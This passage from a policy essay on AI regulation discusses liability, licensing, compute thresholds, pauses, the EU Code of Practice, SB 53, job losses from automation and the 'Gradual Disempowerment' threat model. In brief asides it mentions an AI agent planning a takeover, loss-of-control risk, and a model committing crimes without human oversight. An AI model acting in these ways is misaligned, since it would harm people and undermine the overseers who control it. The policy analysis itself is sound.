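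Liability can also discourage companies from looking for danger. If a developer tests its model and finds hacking skill, a victim's lawyer can use the result as evidence. This problem remains under strict liability, because proof that the company knew of the danger can still increase the damages. Society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, so Ramakrishnan concludes that liability needs to be combined with rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Requiring companies to test their models makes it harder for them to remain ignorant of the dangers.

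### Licences, limits on scale and pauses

Licensing requires a developer to show that a model is acceptable before releasing it. Weil suggests a version that relies on insurers. The law would require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, and a developer that couldn't buy a policy or raise enough capital couldn't deploy the model. An insurer would then have its own money at stake when judging the risk.

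Others have proposed licensed private inspectors who would check AI systems against safety goals set by governments. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, objects that AI companies would pay their own inspectors, just as companies pay the agencies that rate their credit. Stout would rather restrict specific dangerous capabilities and check who has access to them. That could work for hacking tools and virology, but it is less promising for planning, because a regulator can't easily restrict an agent's ability to plan a takeover without also restricting its ability to plan a software project.

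Limits on scale are easier to check than limits on ability. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Crossing this threshold brings extra duties rather than a ban. Friedman warns that a fixed threshold can soon become outdated as designs improve.

A pause is the most drastic limit, and it makes the most sense when a mistake would be irreversible and research might soon find a fix. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

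Some companies have adopted their own safety frameworks, which typically name dangerous abilities, set a threshold for each, and list the safeguards a model needs once it reaches that threshold. Anthropic had also made unilateral commitments to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but it dropped them in February 2026. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that critics cited this decision when they called the company "not a safe AI company" in November.

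The critics are right that a company that can rewrite its own limits may do so when they become expensive. But a company that stops alone bears the whole cost, while competitors may soon create the same danger. Friedman describes this as a race in which each company cuts corners because it can't trust the others to be careful. A pause that bound all of them would remove that excuse, but governments would need a way to verify that companies were complying.

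### How current rules sort harms

European law already treats separable and entangled harms differently, at least in part. The duty to document energy use applies to nearly all providers of general-purpose models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them adversarially and reduce the risks, according to *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026).

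A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess four risks under the Code: loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All four depend heavily on what a model can do.

MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* shows that an earlier draft included a fifth risk, large-scale illegal discrimination, which the final list omits. Leaving it out fits the evidence that developers can reduce much bias separately, though the drafters may have had other reasons. Companies still have to look for further risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

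Under the Code, a company repeats its assessment and its safeguards until it judges every risk acceptable. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) adds that appropriate measures will often have to match "at least the state of the art". This standard is useful for harms that developers know how to remove. For example, if filtering biology texts became the best available practice, a company would need a good reason to skip it. For an entangled risk, even the best available method may leave most of the danger, so the result depends on what the company considers acceptable.

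The evidence for that judgement can also change with the scoring method. Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models on these four risks. When they scored each model by its worst response to each test item instead of its average response, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points. They also let users decide how far capability itself should count as a risk:

Score = S^(1 − w) × (100 − C)^w

Here S is the safety score, C is the capability score and w is the weight on capability, from 0 to 1. A model with a safety score of 81 and a capability score of 64 gets 81 if w is 0, 54 if w is 0.5, and 36 if w is 1. A regulator who thinks good behaviour makes a capable model safe would choose a low weight, and one who worries about theft or jailbreaks would choose a higher weight.

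California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Ramakrishnan explains that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to disclose how they guard against catastrophic misuse. SB 53 also covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Disclosure lets outsiders see whether a company has a plan, though it doesn't remove an entangled risk. It may also help victims, since, according to Lawfare, courts often treat breaking a safety law or ignoring industry standards as strong evidence of negligence.

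*We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. An agreement among the main AI powers could reduce the pressure to race, but the proposed topics don't include a limit on scale or a pause. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the prime minister wants international principles to come before a British AI law.

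### When the harm is the service itself

Some harms occur when AI does exactly what it was bought to do. For example, a company may install a system to answer customers' calls so that it needs fewer people to answer them. No safety filter could remove this loss of jobs, and taxing it would mean taxing the service.

The evidence on jobs in 2026 is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that French companies have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but that total headcount hasn't discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence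 that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

Call centres are a clearer case, though the evidence is mixed. Revelio Labs (2026) estimated in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. But in the Philippines, call centres and similar firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to industry association figures reported by The Straits Times in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

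Compensation suits job loss from automation fairly well, because much of the loss is income. Revelio found that in middle-income countries, half of the call-centre workers who leave find other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Suppose one such worker's pay falls from $10,000 a year to $8,000. Insurance that covered half of the drop would pay $1,000 a year. If the employer saves $5,000 a year by automating the job, a tax on part of that saving could fund the insurance. Money won't replace everything people value in a job, but it can cover their rent while they look for another.

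Young people who couldn't get hired have no previous wage to insure, so they would need other help, such as training or a subsidy for employers who take them on. Requiring proof that AI caused a job loss would be unfair in practice, since even national statisticians struggle to tell whether it did. It would be simpler to help everyone who loses work or can't find it, whatever the cause.

A gradual loss of human influence is harder to compensate. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe how it could happen in *Gradual Disempowerment*, without any AI system rebelling:

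1. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. As AI becomes cheaper and better at these roles, competition pushes each institution to use it instead of people.
3. The institutions then depend less on people, who lose the power to strike, withhold taxes or refuse orders.
4. Losses in one area make others worse, for instance when companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence the law.

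Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments often give less attention to their citizens. No single company causes the loss, and each step may benefit the people who choose it, so a court would find nobody to hold responsible. Weil accepts that liability works poorly for structural harms like this.

Money is also a poor substitute for influence, because people need influence to protect their compensation payments. A worker who loses a job can rely on a government that still needs voters and taxpayers. But if people have lost most of their influence, they may have no way to stop a government from reducing the payments.

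This outcome is far from certain. Pensioners don't work, yet they have a great deal of political power in many democracies, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But those countries still depend on younger workers, so the pensioners' position may not show what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

Governments could try to preserve people's influence directly, for example by requiring that certain decisions be made by human judges and officials. This would give up some of the speed and savings that make AI attractive. Governments could also give citizens shares in AI companies instead of a monthly payment. Shares usually come with votes, and a government may find it harder to confiscate property than to cut a benefit.
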